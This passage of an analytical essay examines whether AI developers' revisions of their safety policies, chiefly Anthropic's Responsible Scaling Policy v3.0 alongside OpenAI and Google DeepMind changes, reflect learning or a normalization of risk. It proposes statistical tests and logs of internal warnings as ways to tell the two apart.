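When Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2024, it gave an unusually frank account of its own lapses, listing four on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). In one, it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. In another, its tests in one area were not designed to show the safety buffer that the policy required between current models and a dangerous ability. The new policy replaced the numerical buffer with an informal estimate.

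In both cases the company failed to meet a rule and then relaxed it. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable. Anthropic found that rushing to meet the deadline made the tests worse, and that nobody could yet predict the buffer reliably. It also judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. But NASA's engineers also had reasons for each larger tolerance, so having a good reason doesn't show whether a company is drifting. Comparing the tests from before and after the change could help. If the six-month tests found dangerous abilities that the quarterly ones had missed, the longer interval was probably an improvement.

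### Safety information or rivals?

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether companies are learning or normalizing risk when they revise their safety standards. If they are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and clarify or strengthen thresholds. If they are normalizing risk, revisions should follow competitive events, become more permissive, and give companies more room to adjust to rivals.

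OpenAI's changes in August 2026 fit the learning explanation well, because they slowed the company's work and followed both an accident and evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability. Its 2025 exception for rivals instead fits the prediction for normalization.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most revealing case. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had repeated the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the latter alone. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen."

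Two weeks earlier, on February 10, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The report suggested that the danger was growing. Anthropic responded by disclosing more and promising less, and it justified the weaker promises by citing what rivals might do. By the test, this change looks more like normalization.

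The new policy keeps some conditional promises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay to match competitors if all those with such models have strong protections. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and the overseeing trust must approve.

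*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, argues that admitting constraints is better than keeping promises the company would not follow in practice. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, withdrawing its promise to do so removed no real safety margin, though outsiders had been relying on a protection that did not exist. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but Google DeepMind's next revision, seven weeks later, was stricter.

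The test also misses pressure that comes from a company's own release schedule rather than from a rival. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it, to Claude Opus 4. It said the small number of employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risks it was guarding against. That may be correct, but a company about to fall short of its own standard has a motive to find such reasons.

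### How much the revisions can settle

Rivals' important releases are so common that timing alone is weak evidence that competition caused a change in safety policy. If such releases came at random, once a month on average, 63 percent of dates would have at least one in the previous 30 days, and 86 percent would have one in the previous 60. Google DeepMind published the stricter version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework 15 days after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1. A rival's release can also inform safety decisions, because it shows what AI can now do.

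If normalization raised the first figure from 63 to 90 percent for revisions that loosen a framework, researchers would need 15 such revisions to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, with less than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. They would count it as detected if at least 13 of the 15 followed a recent rival release. The table has only four such revisions, three of them from Anthropic. The same people may have written several of them, so they may not be independent either.

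Google DeepMind's record is hard to reconcile with the claim that every developer steadily loosens its rules, and Anthropic's stated reasons for version 3.0 rule out the claim that companies revise their rules only in response to safety evidence. These few cases cannot show whether the industry's margins are shrinking, because a company can tighten its framework while its staff ignore it, or loosen a promise without changing its practice. OpenAI's framework did not prevent the gaps in monitoring that preceded the Hugging Face incident.

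Researchers could learn more from the revisions by having people rate each change without knowing which company made it or when. They would also need to finalize the list of safety findings and rival events before seeing the ratings.

Records of internal decisions would be even more informative. A developer could log every serious warning, who received it, whether work stopped, and who decided to resume it and why. An outside body could review the log each year. If similar warnings stopped work less often over time, and the recorded reasons increasingly cited earlier warnings that weren't followed by harm, this would match the pattern Vaughan found at NASA. A log of OpenAI's warnings and decisions from May to July 2026 would be a good place to start.
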